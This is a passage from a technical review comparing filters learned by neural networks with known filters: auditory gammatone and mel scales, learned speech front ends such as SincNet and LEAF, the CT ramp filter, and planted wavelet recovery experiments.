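Unlike a convolution, a ReLU can create new frequencies. If a high-pass kernel outputs the wave cos(50x), the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the wave's average from zero to 1/π, or about 0.32.

When its input is the sum of two waves, the ReLU also creates large-scale patterns. The sum cos(50x) + cos(53x) is a fast wave whose height rises and falls slowly, three times across the domain. Before the ReLU, the positive and negative halves cancel, so the sum contains nothing at k = 3. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a wave at k = 3 with an amplitude of 8/(3π²), about 0.27 times that of each original wave. A high-pass kernel can therefore contribute to the large scales of the network's prediction, because it passes the two original waves to the ReLU, while a low-pass kernel would remove them.

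Subel and colleagues account for this effect by writing the spectrum after a ReLU as the spectrum before it, convolved with the spectrum of a map that is 1 where the signal is positive and 0 elsewhere. The map depends on the input, so no fixed frequency response describes the layer. They measured the spectra on both sides of the ReLU and found that Case 1 was the only case where the ReLU contributed significantly to the changes after retraining. Case 1 also contains the only strongly changed kernel in layer 2 that did not become low-pass, and they suggest that such complex filters work by changing where the signal is positive.

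The ReLU made almost no difference for the new low-pass kernel examined in layer 2. A likely reason is that the inputs to layer 2 have already passed through a ReLU and are never negative, so a kernel with mostly positive weights adds a mostly positive signal, which the next ReLU barely changes. The ReLU did affect the result for the high-pass kernel in layer 10, which has weights of both signs.

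Each channel also adds the outputs of 64 kernels before the ReLU, so a low-pass kernel and a high-pass kernel on similar input channels can combine into a filter that passes all frequencies. Counting the kernels of each type does not show how often this happens.

Pahlavan and colleagues acknowledge that the layers and the nonlinearity make it hard to tell what each kernel contributes. Their network uses a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU, but this function also creates new frequencies when its inputs are large. They propose starting future networks from low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters instead of random weights. When they tried to train from random weights using only the long-term wind statistics, over 95% of the trial simulations failed at each step. If this training succeeded when started from the known filters but failed when started from random kernels of the same size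 and strength, that would be good evidence that the types of filter matter.

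## Speech and audio networks compared with filters of the ear

Sound usually reaches a network as a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings taken perhaps 16,000 times a second, so the first-layer filters are one-dimensional. Researchers compare these filters with those of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that splits sound into frequency bands. Each fibre of the auditory nerve, which runs from the cochlea to the brain, responds to a narrow range of frequencies, and the range is generally wider for fibres tuned to higher frequencies. A network's filters can resemble the ear's in shape, in spacing along the frequency axis, or in both.

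### The gammatone filter and the mel scale

The usual formula for an auditory filter's shape is the gammatone, a tone under an envelope that rises quickly and dies away slowly. *Neuromorphic Auditory Perception by Neural Spiketrum* (2023) gives it as

g(t) = a·t^(n−1)·exp(−2πbt)·cos(2πft + φ),

where t is the time since the filter's response began, a the amplitude, n the order, b the bandwidth, f the centre frequency and φ the phase. The envelope has the form of the gamma distribution in statistics, hence the name. Johannesma proposed the formula in 1972 to describe recordings from the cochlear nucleus of cats, where the auditory nerve enters the brain.

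The bandwidth comes from experiments on people with normal hearing. *Computational models of sound-quality metrics using method for calculating loudness* (2023) uses n = 4 and sets b to 1.019 times the equivalent rectangular bandwidth,

ERB(f) = 24.7·(4.37·f/1000 + 1).

A fourth-order gammatone filter matched to human hearing has an equivalent rectangular bandwidth of 133 Hz at a centre frequency of 1,000 Hz and 457 Hz at 4,000 Hz. At 1,000 Hz, its envelope takes 1.9 milliseconds to rise from half its peak height to its peak and 3.0 milliseconds to fall back to half.

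A gammatone has an asymmetric envelope and a Gabor function has a symmetric one, but this difference has little effect on a fit score. When the envelope covers many cycles, a gammatone of order 4 has a correlation of about 0.987 with the best-fitting Gabor function. Telling whether a filter is a gammatone or a Gabor function therefore requires looking at the asymmetry of its envelope.

The mel scale concerns spacing. In 1937, Stevens, Volkmann and Newman asked listeners to judge which pitches were equally far apart, and built a scale on which equal steps sound equal. A tone of 1,000 Hz has a pitch of 1,000 mels. The most common formula is

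m = 2595·log₁₀(1 + f/700).

For 4,000 Hz, 1 + f/700 is 6.71, its logarithm is 0.827, and m is 2,146 mels. A 4,000 Hz tone thus has four times the frequency of a 1,000 Hz tone but only about twice the pitch. Several other formulas are in use. Donald Greenwood, a student of Stevens who worked on the experiments in 1956, thinks flaws in how they were run biased the scale.

The ERB formula gives another scale, on which each step is one bandwidth wide. This scale puts more filters at low frequencies than the mel scale does. If 40 filters are equally spaced between 0 and 8,000 Hz, 5 have centres below 1,000 Hz when the spacing is in hertz, 14 when it is in mels and 19 when it is on the ERB scale.

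Speech recognisers long relied on a fixed mel filter bank, which typically measures the energy in 40 bands every 10 milliseconds and takes its logarithm. Learned audio filters usually replace this step, so the mel bank is a reference for both their form and their performance.

### Codes learned from natural sounds

Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, applied independent component analysis to short pieces of sound, as Bell and Sejnowski had done with patches of photographs. Animal vocalisations produced filters like those of a Fourier transform, which are long waves with similar bandwidth at every frequency. Environmental sounds such as cracking twigs produced filters like those of a wavelet transform, which are shorter and have wider bands at high frequencies. The filters' bandwidth grew with frequency as it does in the auditory nerve only when Lewicki combined the two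 classes of sound.

Long, narrowly tuned filters can represent a call that holds its pitch with few coefficients, and short filters can do the same for a crack lasting a few milliseconds. DeWeese and Zador (2006), in *Neurobiology*, illustrate the general point by noting that someone allowed only four words to describe musical instruments would choose different words for a rock band than for an orchestra.

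The mixture therefore works like a free parameter. Nobody knows in what proportions calls, twigs and rain shaped the ears of cats, so a researcher who can vary the proportions has a good chance of finding some that fit. Speech is a stricter test because it needs no mixing. Lewicki's filters for speech also matched the tuning of the cat's auditory nerve. Stilp and Assgari (2015) point out in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system* that this result rested on American English alone, and they repeated the analysis on other languages. Their poster on the work (Stilp and Assgari, 2015) compares 14 languages by how sharply the filters are tuned and reports that the match extends to a wide variety of them. Since cats' ears did not evolve to hear speech, Lewicki suggested that speech makes efficient use of the way mammals' ears already work.

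Independent component analysis cuts sound into blocks of fixed length, so it has to learn copies of the same filter at different positions within the block. Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, a forerunner of their 2006 paper in *Nature*, removed the blocks. Their model writes a sound as

x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sₘᵢ·φₘ(t − τₘᵢ) + noise,

where each kernel φₘ can occur at any times τₘᵢ with any strengths sₘᵢ. Each occurrence stands for a burst of nerve impulses. To encode a sound, the program finds the kernel and time that best match it, subtracts that piece, and repeats until the next match would be too weak. It then changes each kernel in proportion to its strengths and to what the code failed to reconstruct. As in sparse coding of images, a few large coefficients do most of the work.

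Each of the 30 kernels started as 100 samples of random noise, and training could change its length. After training on spoken sentences, all were band-pass, with a sharp attack and a gradual decay. Smith and Lewicki compared each kernel with impulse responses that other researchers had estimated for fibres in the cat's auditory nerve. The correlation was above 0.8 for 25 kernels and above 0.5 for the other five.

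These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Smith and Lewicki picked the recorded filter closest to each kernel in centre frequency and envelope, then aligned the two by hand. A correlation of 0.8 also leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, and a symmetric filter with the right frequency and width could reach the same value. The asymmetry of the kernels is better evidence, because they started as noise. The plot of bandwidth against centre frequency is also better evidence, because the 30 kernels follow the slope of the cat data and the comparison doesn't depend on chosen pairs.

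Smith and Lewicki also replaced the learned kernels with gammatones for comparison. The learned kernels encoded sound slightly but significantly more efficiently, particularly music, for which training had produced longer kernels. At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, the learned kernels preserved speech with about twice the fidelity of Fourier or wavelet codes. Above 60 kilobits per second, the Fourier and wavelet codes did better, perhaps because training had never fitted the kernels to the faintest parts of the signal.

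For the 2006 version, Smith and Lewicki also trained on a mixture of mammal calls, brief environmental sounds and steady sounds such as rain. Runs that started from different random weights gave similar kernels, so the starting weights can't account for the kernels' resemblance to the ear's filters, although the choice of sounds still matters.

### Networks trained on raw waveforms

A speech recogniser learns to identify words or speech sounds, and its loss does not reward encoding the waveform compactly. To compare its filters with an auditory scale, researchers compute each filter's frequency response, take the frequency of the peak as the centre frequency, sort the filters from low to high, and plot centre frequency against rank. Filters spaced equally in hertz give a straight line, while filters spaced equally on the mel scale give a curve that starts shallow and steepens.

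Sorting filters by peak frequency makes any curve rise, even that of an untrained bank, so only the bend is informative. Long filters with independent random weights peak at all frequencies about equally often, so their curve is roughly straight.

Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, trained such filters together with a large recogniser on over 2,000 hours of speech and matched the accuracy of a mel filter bank. Weiss's talk *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms* (2015) gives word error rates of 13.7% for the learned filters and 14.0% for the mel bank on clean recordings, and 16.2% for both in moderate noise. Most of the 40 learned filters, each 25 milliseconds long, were band-pass, and their bandwidth increased with centre frequency.

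Twenty of the 40 learned filters peaked below 1,000 Hz, compared with about ten in the mel bank that Weiss plotted beside them. If the peaks had fallen at random, about five would typically be below 1,000 Hz, and the chance of 20 or more would be about one in a hundred million. Twenty is close to the 19 expected from the ERB scale, and Weiss calls the filters "somewhat consistent" with that scale.

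The starting values could explain this agreement. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sainath's group used gammatones as the starting filters, and gammatone banks commonly follow the ERB scale. A bank that started on that scale and barely changed during training would produce the same curve.

The filters in larger banks are harder to attribute to the initialization. In these banks, more than 80 filters peaked below 1,000 Hz, and not all were band-pass. Some had very wide bands, and others had several peaks at multiples of one frequency, as voiced speech does. A gammatone has a single peak, so training must have added the extra peaks.

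Architecture also affects the spacing. In *Learning Multiscale Features Directly From Waveforms* (2016), a network with filters of several lengths learned low frequencies in the long filters and high frequencies in the short ones. A 100 Hz tone takes 10 milliseconds to complete one cycle, and a filter much shorter than that can't distinguish the tone from a slow drift.

### Gabor filters that became lopsided

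In *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (2017), Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues started with 40 complex Gabor filters whose centres and widths matched a mel filterbank, then trained every weight freely on TIMIT, a standard collection of spoken sentences. Training "mostly preserved" the mel spacing but made the bandwidths vary a lot. Some filters also became asymmetric, with a sharp attack and a slow decay.

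The asymmetry is good evidence of learning, because a Gabor function has none and the training rule did not favour it. It also makes the filters more like those of the ear. The preserved spacing is much weaker evidence, because it was there at the start.

Training also partly removed the quarter-cycle offset between the two waves that made up each starting filter. This offset let their combined output follow the loudness of one band regardless of phase. A ratio of 0 means a pair has kept this property perfectly, and 1 means it has lost it entirely. The trained filters averaged 0.26, and the largest departures were mostly between 1,000 and 3,000 Hz.

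With random starting weights, the error rate for speech sounds in this experiment was 31.7%, compared with 20.3% for filters started on the mel scale and 20.6% for an ordinary mel bank. Taken alone, this result would suggest that a recogniser needs an auditory starting point.

In their 2018 paper, Zeghidour and colleagues traced the problem to the low-pass step after each filter, which smooths the output before the network keeps one value every 10 milliseconds. In the earlier experiment this step had also started from random weights. They gave it a standard smooth window, added a normalisation step, and trained the network on recordings of newspaper text read aloud. The table gives word error rates on the test recordings; the rate with a mel bank was 6.6%.

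| Front end | Low-pass step | Auditory or Gabor start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gammatone type | Fixed window | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Gammatone type | Maximum over the window | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Gabor type | Fixed window | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| Gabor type | Window at first, then trained | 6.3% | 5.8% |

With the better low-pass step, filters that start from random values do about as well as filters that start from designed ones. The Gabor-type filters with random starts have a small advantage, but it mostly disappears on the validation recordings, so it may be noise.

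Either training can find a good spacing from a random start, or the spacing doesn't matter much to this recogniser. The 2018 paper reports only error rates. Sorting the randomly started filters by centre frequency and plotting them against the mel curve would show which explanation is right.

### SincNet and LEAF

In some front ends, training adjusts only the parameters of a formula, as in the Gabor layers for images. Ravanelli and Bengio introduced SincNet in 2018. Its filters are ideal band-pass filters with two trainable numbers, the lower and upper cut-off frequencies f₁ and f₂:

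h(n) = [sin(2πf₂n) − sin(2πf₁n)] / (πn).

Here n counts samples from the centre, and the frequencies are in cycles per sample. The formula subtracts one low-pass filter from another, leaving the band between the cut-offs. An ideal filter is infinitely long, so SincNet truncates it with a smooth window.

*LEAF* (2021) uses complex Gabor functions, which need no added window and, as Gabor showed, are optimally localised in time and frequency. It learns the centre frequency and bandwidth of each filter. It then squares the magnitude of each filter's output, smooths the result with a Gaussian of trainable width, and compresses loud sounds more than quiet ones, using trainable settings.

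Every SincNet filter is band-pass and every LEAF filter is a Gabor function, whatever the data, so their shapes are not evidence of which shapes training tends to produce. Only their centre frequencies and bandwidths can be informative, and designers normally initialise these on the mel scale.

It is uncertain whether learned filters improve on a fixed mel filterbank. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, built a version of LEAF that matched the original's accuracy with 3% of the computation. On six audio tasks, neither version consistently outperformed the fixed filterbank.

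### How far the filters move

Several groups had noticed that filters started on the mel scale end up close to it, but this does not by itself show that the mel scale is right for the task. In *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested this with 40 LEAF filters and four starting arrangements. Two followed perceptual scales, mel and Bark (another scale based on hearing). One spaced the centres equally in hertz with constant bandwidth, and one placed them at random.

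They trained each version on two tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species from recordings. Speech has most of its energy between 300 and 3,400 Hz, while birdsong lies mostly between 800 and 8,000 Hz, so the best filters for the two tasks should differ.

A LEAF filter has a bell-shaped frequency response, which Anderson and colleagues treated as a probability distribution. They measured movement by the Jensen-Shannon distance between the response P before training and the response Q after it. With M = (P + Q)/2,

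D(P, Q) = √{½·Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½·Σ Q·log₂(Q/M)}.

The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two responses don't overlap. If a filter keeps its width and only its centre shifts, a distance of 0.07 means a shift of about a sixth of the bell's standard deviation, and 0.51 means a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The same shift in hertz therefore produces a larger distance for a narrow low-frequency filter than for a wide one.

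In the table, "fixed" means the filters kept their starting values while the rest of the network trained. The speech score is the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Start | Speech: distance moved | Speech: fixed → trained | Birds: distance moved | Birds: fixed → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in hertz | 0.07 | 0.839 → 0.858 | 0.43 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
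| Mel | 0.13 | 0.778 → 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.816 → 0.846 | 0.30 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.765 → 0.759 | 0.51 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

For speech, the filters stayed close to where they started. The bank spaced equally in hertz moved least and scored best of the four, although earlier work had called it suboptimal for both tasks. An ordinary mel front end with no trainable parts scored higher than all four, at 0.881, so the small movement does not show that equal spacing in hertz is the right scale for speech.

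The filters moved further for bird sounds, but not towards the mel scale. The random bank shifted towards equal spacing in hertz, and the other three kept their overall arrangement.

So a mel bank that hardly moves isn't evidence that training leads to the mel scale. Filters that started there would stay if the mel scale were the best arrangement, but they would also stay if training hardly moved any filters. Starting from other arrangements distinguishes the two cases, and in this experiment those filters stayed where they started too. Better evidence would be filters that started from several different arrangements and all ended near the mel curve. Boyd and colleagues found this kind of evidence for iris kernels, which reached similar shapes from random weights and from Gabor functions.

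Anderson and colleagues blame the optimisation, arguing that all four banks would reach similar performance if it worked properly. The speech results support this argument, because the random bank finished far behind the others and training its filters made it slightly worse. For birds, the trained banks are all within two points of one another, so the exact arrangement of the filters may matter little. Later layers can adapt to the filters they receive, as in the texture network of Bianconi and colleagues.

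The shape of the filters may contribute to the problem. A Gaussian response falls to 0.03% of its peak four standard deviations from its centre. A narrow filter passes almost nothing from frequencies that far away, so the error signal contains almost no information about whether the filter would be more useful there.

### Self-supervised and recent audio models

Filters move further from the mel scale when a network trains without labels. *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) trained LEAF and SincNet both with labels and with self-supervision, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings, for instance by learning which clips come from the same recording. It then plotted the learned centre frequencies against the mel curve. With self-supervision, the filters diverged strongly from the mel scale and covered a broader range of frequencies.

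The best starting point also changed. Random starts worked well with labels, though not quite as well as mel starts, but could outperform them without labels, which the paper calls counterintuitive. Training the filters also helped more without labels. When a simple classifier used the learned features, LEAF started on the mel scale gained 14 percentage points over a fixed mel bank. The lack of movement that Anderson and colleagues found is therefore not inherent to LEAF's formula.

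Freely learned filters in newer speech recognisers still resemble the filters of the ear. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) compares three designs for the first layer, including that of wav2vec, a self-supervised speech model. The paper's own front end learned band-pass filters with characteristics similar to those of a gammatone bank. The comparison is by eye, from plots of the frequency responses, with no fit score.

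The same paper also plots the filters in their original order, without the usual sorting. The order looked random in the wav2vec design and in an older front end, but in the new front end, neighbouring filters formed groups with rising or falling centre frequencies. These groups formed because the new front end's next layers use 3 × 3 kernels, which combine only neighbouring channels, so it helps if those channels hold similar frequencies.

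*Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) presents a front end that retunes its filters for every short frame of sound. Each filter's response depends on the input, so such front ends have no single curve to compare with the ear's filters.

Networks trained on animal calls help test how far the human scales apply. *On feature representations for marmoset vocal communication analysis* (2025) examines networks trained on the calls of marmosets, small monkeys whose calls mostly lie above 8,000 Hz. It scales the frequency responses of all 128 first-layer filters to equal strength and adds them up. When the recordings included higher frequencies, the total also emphasised regions around 10,000 Hz and above, where the mel scale is coarse. The total also differed between tasks, such as identifying the call type or the caller. It doesn't reveal the individual filters, because many narrow filters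 and a few broad ones can add up to the same curve.

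## Tests in which the correct filter is known

Nobody knows in advance which filters a speech recogniser or an image classifier should learn, so a match or mismatch with a formula is hard to interpret. In a few problems the correct filter is known, either because mathematicians have derived it or because researchers used it to make the data. If a method fails to recover a filter that was used to make the data, researchers can't trust it to find an unknown one.

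Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) describe the general procedure in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. A researcher defines a simple process, generates a large amount of data from it, trains a network until it predicts almost perfectly, and then checks whether the interpretation of the network recovers the process. Singh and colleagues consider this a weaker check than a new experiment, because it depends on how closely the simulation resembles reality. Olshausen and Field's test on artificial images and the 2026 experiment on diffusion were both of this kind.

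Researchers use "recovery" for several results. Training may produce exactly the planted weights. It may also produce the same function at another position or scale, as when the planted filter is (1, −1) and the learned one is (0, 2, −2). Or, as with the iris kernels, the network may learn a filter with a different shape but perform as well as it would with the known filter.

### The ramp filter in tomography

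A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through a body from many directions. Each detector reading gives the total absorption along one line, and a row of readings from one direction is a projection. The simplest way to make an image is back-projection, which spreads each reading evenly along its line and adds up the results from all directions, but the resulting image is blurred.

The blur arises because back-projection overcounts low frequencies. The Fourier transform of one projection is a slice through the centre of the image's two-dimensional Fourier transform. Slices from different directions all cross at the centre, so they are close together at low frequencies and far apart at high ones. The distance between neighbouring slices is proportional to the frequency |ω|, so back-projection weights each frequency by a factor of 1/|ω|. Filtered back-projection corrects this by first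 multiplying each projection's Fourier transform by |ω|. This filter is called the ramp filter because a plot of |ω| is a straight line rising from zero.

The derivation assumes infinitely many projections and infinitely small detector pixels. Real detectors have pixels, so the filter needs a discrete form. Ramachandran and Lakshminarayanan published one in 1971, now called the Ram-Lak filter. With one pixel as the unit of length, its weights are

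h(0) = 1/4, h(n) = −1/(π²n²) for odd n, and h(n) = 0 for other even n.

One shortcut is to sample the ramp |ω| at the available frequencies instead. The table compares the two methods for a row of eight pixels.

| Cycles per pixel | Sampled ramp | Ram-Lak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 2/8 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| 4/8 | 0.500 | 0.475 |

The two filters have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but their small difference at zero frequency matters. The sampled ramp makes every filtered projection average zero across the detector, whereas a correctly filtered projection averages zero only over an infinitely long line. Its negative tails extend past the detector's edges, so the part inside has a positive average. Removing that average makes the whole image too dark (a dc shift) and can make uniform areas look hollow (cupping). On a row of 512 pixels,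 the Ram-Lak filter's response at zero frequency is less than a thousandth of its peak, but omitting it causes an error in every projection, and these errors add up across the image.

### Learning the reconstruction filter

Syben, Stimpel and colleagues (2017), in *Precision Learning*, wrote filtered back-projection as a network,

x̂ = Aᵀ·F⁻¹·K·F·p,

where p holds the projections, F is the Fourier transform, K multiplies each frequency by its own weight, and Aᵀ is back-projection. The weights in K were the only ones that training could change. The loss was half the squared difference between the reconstruction x̂ and the true image.

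They started K from a ramp they had deliberately worsened by doubling the width of its zero-valued part, which exaggerates cupping. They then made 20 training passes through a set of ten simulated discs of increasing size on a grid of 512 × 512 pixels. The discs suit the problem because a very small one acts almost like a single point, while a large one has a wide uniform area where cupping and dc shift produce large errors for gradient descent to correct.

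The learned filter moved towards the Ram-Lak filter. The next table gives the mean absolute error for a disc, and for a CT slice of a pig's head that was not in the training set. The pig errors are in Hounsfield units, where air is −1,000 and water is 0.

| Filter | Disc | Pig's head |
|---|---|---|
| Worsened ramp (the start) | 23.5% | – |
| Learned | 2.3% | 84 |
| Ram-Lak | 1.0% | 67 |

For the disc, training closed about 94% of the gap between the starting filter and Ram-Lak. This improvement can't have come from the starting weights, because they contained the error that training removed. The result for the pig's head shows that the filter isn't specific to discs.

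Training had to correct only a small part of the filter, however, because a ramp already agrees with Ram-Lak at almost every frequency. Syben and colleagues call the ramp "a very strong pre-training". Starting K from random weights would test whether training can find the whole ramp. The benefit over an ordinary sampled ramp is also smaller than 23.5%, because an ordinary ramp causes less cupping than the worsened one. According to Syben and colleagues, Floyd had already trained a fully connected network to learn a discrete ramp for a related type of medical scan in 1991, but had not analysed the ramp's discretisation in detail.

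Training also stopped short of the best filter available. The network could have represented Ram-Lak exactly, and Ram-Lak gave a smaller error even on a disc from the training set. Syben and colleagues suggest that their training settings, which they chose by rule of thumb, may be responsible. They report no distance between the learned weights and the Ram-Lak weights, so the evidence for recovery consists of plots and reconstruction errors. *PYRO-NN* (2019), which presents software for training such networks, repeats the experiment, and its filter also starts from the ramp and converges towards Ram-Lak.

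Ram-Lak is the correct answer only for this training goal. It amplifies noise along with other high frequencies, so engineers often use smoother versions such as the Shepp-Logan filter. Syben and colleagues expect that adding noise to the training data would produce a similar filter. *Spatially-Adaptive Reconstruction in Computed Tomography Based on Statistical Learning* (2010) shows how the goal can change the filter. It describes two-dimensional kernels that combine neighbouring projections, one trained to produce a sharp image and one to produce a blurred image. The central column of each resembled Ram-Lak, but the weights away from the centre decayed quickly only in the sharp kernel. A researcher who expected Ram-Lak in every case would wrongly count the blurring kernel as a failure.

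### The conditions for an orthogonal wavelet

With wavelets, researchers can plant any of a large number of correct answers. For the low-pass filter h of a discrete wavelet transform to generate an orthogonal wavelet, its weights must satisfy

Σₙ h[n] = √2,

Σₙ h[n]·h[n − 2k] = 1 for k = 0, and 0 for every other whole number k.

The second line says that h has length 1 and is orthogonal to copies of itself shifted by two, four or more samples. In terms of the frequency response, it is equivalent to

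|H(ω)|² + |H(ω + π)|² = 2 for all ω.

A filter h with N weights also determines the high-pass filter, g[n] = (−1)ⁿ·h[N − 1 − n], whose weights are those of h in reverse order with every second sign flipped.

Haar's low-pass filter is h = (1, 1)/√2. Its weights add up to 2/√2 = √2, and their squares add up to ½ + ½ = 1. A copy shifted by two samples doesn't overlap the original, so their inner product is 0. The squared response is |H(ω)|² = 1 + cos ω, and adding |H(ω + π)|² = 1 − cos ω gives 2. The formula for g gives (1, −1)/√2, Haar's difference filter.

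The blur (1, 2, 1)·√2/4 has the right sum but fails because its squares add up to 0.75 instead of 1, and its product with a copy shifted by two samples is 0.125 instead of 0. A technical condition also requires that the response of h not reach zero anywhere between −π/2 and π/2. This excludes (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2, for example, which satisfies both equations but has a response of zero at π/3.

For a filter with N weights (N even), the equations impose N/2 + 1 constraints and leave N/2 − 1 free parameters. A four-weight filter has one free parameter, and a ten-weight filter has four. Daubechies used this freedom to make g give zero output for low-degree polynomials, while a trainable wavelet network uses it to fit the data. The equations also make a chance match more likely, because any two ten-weight filters that satisfy them share six constraints on their ten weights. A fair estimate of how often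 filters match by chance would therefore use random filters that also satisfy the equations.

### Planting a wavelet in sparse signals

Recoskie and Mann (2018), in *Learning Sparse Wavelet Representations*, built a network that computes a wavelet transform and then inverts it. Every layer uses the same two filters, h and g, and only h is trainable. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, plus half the sum of the absolute wavelet coefficients, plus half of a penalty for breaking three conditions: h must have Euclidean norm 1, h must sum to √2, and g must sum to zero.

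For a four-weight filter, these three conditions imply the condition on shifted copies. For a longer filter, they only make the products at different shifts sum to zero. Minimizing the reconstruction error has to make each product zero, since the network can rebuild every signal perfectly only if the filters are orthogonal. Random filters that satisfied the three conditions produced wavelets with no visible structure, so the conditions alone don't make a filter look like a known one.

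In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Sparse Orthogonal Wavelet Filters*, Recoskie (2018) tested the network on signals built from known wavelets. He set each wavelet coefficient to zero with a probability of 90% and otherwise drew it at random between −1 and 1, then used the inverse transform of a known wavelet to turn the coefficients into signals of 1,024 samples. The network received only the signals. He used three wavelet families: Daubechies wavelets, Symlets (a more symmetric variant) and Coiflets, whose low-pass filters meet extra smoothness conditions.

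The distance in the table is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the learned and planted low-pass filters, taken at the circular shift that makes them most similar. The two columns on the right come from networks with 20 weights available, more than they needed.

| Planted wavelet | Correct length | 20 weights | 20 weights, noisy signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daubechies 3 (6 weights) | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 | 0.0010 |
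| Symlet 5 (10 weights) | 0.0016 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| Coiflet 2 (12 weights) | 0.0006 | 0.000003 | 0.0056 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.10, on signals scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The largest distance, 0.0056, corresponds to a remainder of about 11%, roughly the difference between the second derivative of a Gaussian and the best-fitting Gabor function. Without noise, the network recovered the Daubechies wavelets almost exactly. When the correct filter was a four-weight Daubechies filter and Recoskie allowed the network 6, 8, 10 or 20 weights, it learned the four correct weights and the rest tended to zero, although the loss did not penalise extra weights.

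The learned filters were closer to the true Symlet and Coiflet with 20 weights than with the correct number. Filters of either length could represent the correct answer, so the larger distances at the correct length are probably due to gradient descent stopping at a poor solution. Extra weights let the filter fit at several positions within the window, which may make a good solution easier to reach.

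### When the planted wavelet isn't the best answer

All these signals were sparse, with about one coefficient in ten nonzero. Tai and E (2015) varied that proportion in *Multiscale Adaptive Representation of Signals*. They optimised the filters directly instead of training a network, using simulated annealing, a search method that can escape from poor solutions. They planted Daubechies wavelets of four sizes and counted a run as successful if the learned filters differed from the planted ones by less than 0.0001.

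When 10%, 20% or 30% of the coefficients were nonzero, all ten runs for each wavelet succeeded. At 40%, all runs succeeded for the two shorter wavelets and none for the two longer ones. At 50%, every run failed.

For signals made from dense combinations, the search found filters whose coefficients had a smaller absolute sum than those of the planted wavelet. Tai and E's rule for choosing filters favoured smaller sums, so the planted wavelet was no longer the best answer, and poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures. In the extreme case, all the coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance. Any orthogonal wavelet turns such numbers into white noise, so no method can recover the planted wavelet from the signals.

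Planted tests give limited evidence about real data. Recovery from sparse signals shows that the method works when the signals have a sparse description in some wavelet. Nobody can check whether photographs or speech have such a description without first choosing a wavelet.

For some more natural signals, the correct filter can be derived mathematically. Tai and E took signals that switch between long runs of +1 and −1, and searched for two filters with two weights each. The search returned the Haar filters, which agrees with their analysis for long runs. Recoskie and Mann trained 20-weight filters on piano recordings and on sums of up to five sine, sawtooth or square waves with random phases. Only the square waves produced a symmetric wavelet. Recoskie notes that Haar's is the only real orthogonal wavelet of finite length that is symmetric, so this wavelet must be close to Haar's.

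For the other signals, the correct wavelet is unknown. Training on sawtooth waves produced a triangular wavelet, and training on sine waves produced one that looks like a short stretch of a sine wave. Recoskie and Mann compared each learned wavelet with the closest one from the Haar, Daubechies, Symlet and Coiflet families. There is always a closest one, so the comparison describes the learned wavelet but can't show that training found the correct wavelet.

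### Filters that stay near Daubechies

Michau, Frusque and Fink (2021), in *Fully Learnable Deep Wavelet Transform for Unsupervised Monitoring of High-Frequency Time Series*, built a similar network to detect faults in industrial machines from their sound. Each level of the transform learns its own eight-weight filter, h, and computes its other three filters from h by fixed rules. Each level also learns two thresholds, one for positive and one for negative coefficients, and sets coefficients between them to almost zero. With 17 levels, the network has only 170 trainable numbers. The loss combines the average reconstruction error with the average size of the coefficients. Michau and colleagues did not require the filters to be orthogonal.

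After training on the sounds of a slide rail, the filters for the highest frequencies were very close to what Michau and colleagues call the "original" Daubechies filters, while the filters for lower frequencies had moved further away. The thresholds at the high-frequency levels were high, up to 0.3, and almost all the coefficients there were zero. Michau and colleagues conclude that these filters were irrelevant to the output, which would explain why they stayed close to Daubechies. Their closeness may therefore not show that training recovered the correct filters.

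The low-pass filters at those levels still pass the signal on to later levels, so they can't be completely irrelevant. But if most of the useful sound is at much lower frequencies, it changes little over eight samples, and any filter whose weights have the right sum passes it about equally well. Training would then do little to change the individual weights. A follow-up on railway tracks, *Acceleration-guided Acoustic Signal Denoising Framework Based on Learnable Wavelet Transform* (2022), states explicitly that its filters start as Daubechies wavelets with eight weights, so a close match to Daubechies in networks like these can mean that training did not change the filter.

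Detection scores don't show which filter is correct either. Michau and colleagues measured fault detection by the area under the curve, as in the speech-detection test. For valves, fixed Daubechies filters scored 92.7% and learned ones 92.8%. Across all four types of machine, fixed filters scored 85.5% and learned ones 88.6%, but part of this gain came from the thresholds. Letting every filter vary independently lowered the score to 85.5%, probably because training became unstable.

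Newer work also applies trainable wavelets to data for which the correct filter is unknown. *Effective Series Decomposition and Components Learning for Time Series Generation* (2025) requires its filters to be orthogonal and to have six weights, like the six-weight Daubechies filter, which leaves two free parameters. The learned wavelets differ from the Daubechies wavelet in ways that depend on the dataset. For the load on electricity transformers, which has frequent spikes, the wavelet oscillates more. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) learns low-pass and high-pass filters for share prices and interprets them through their frequency responses. These responses show what each filter does to prices, but the data contain no planted filter to compare it with.

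### Extracting a wavelet from a trained network

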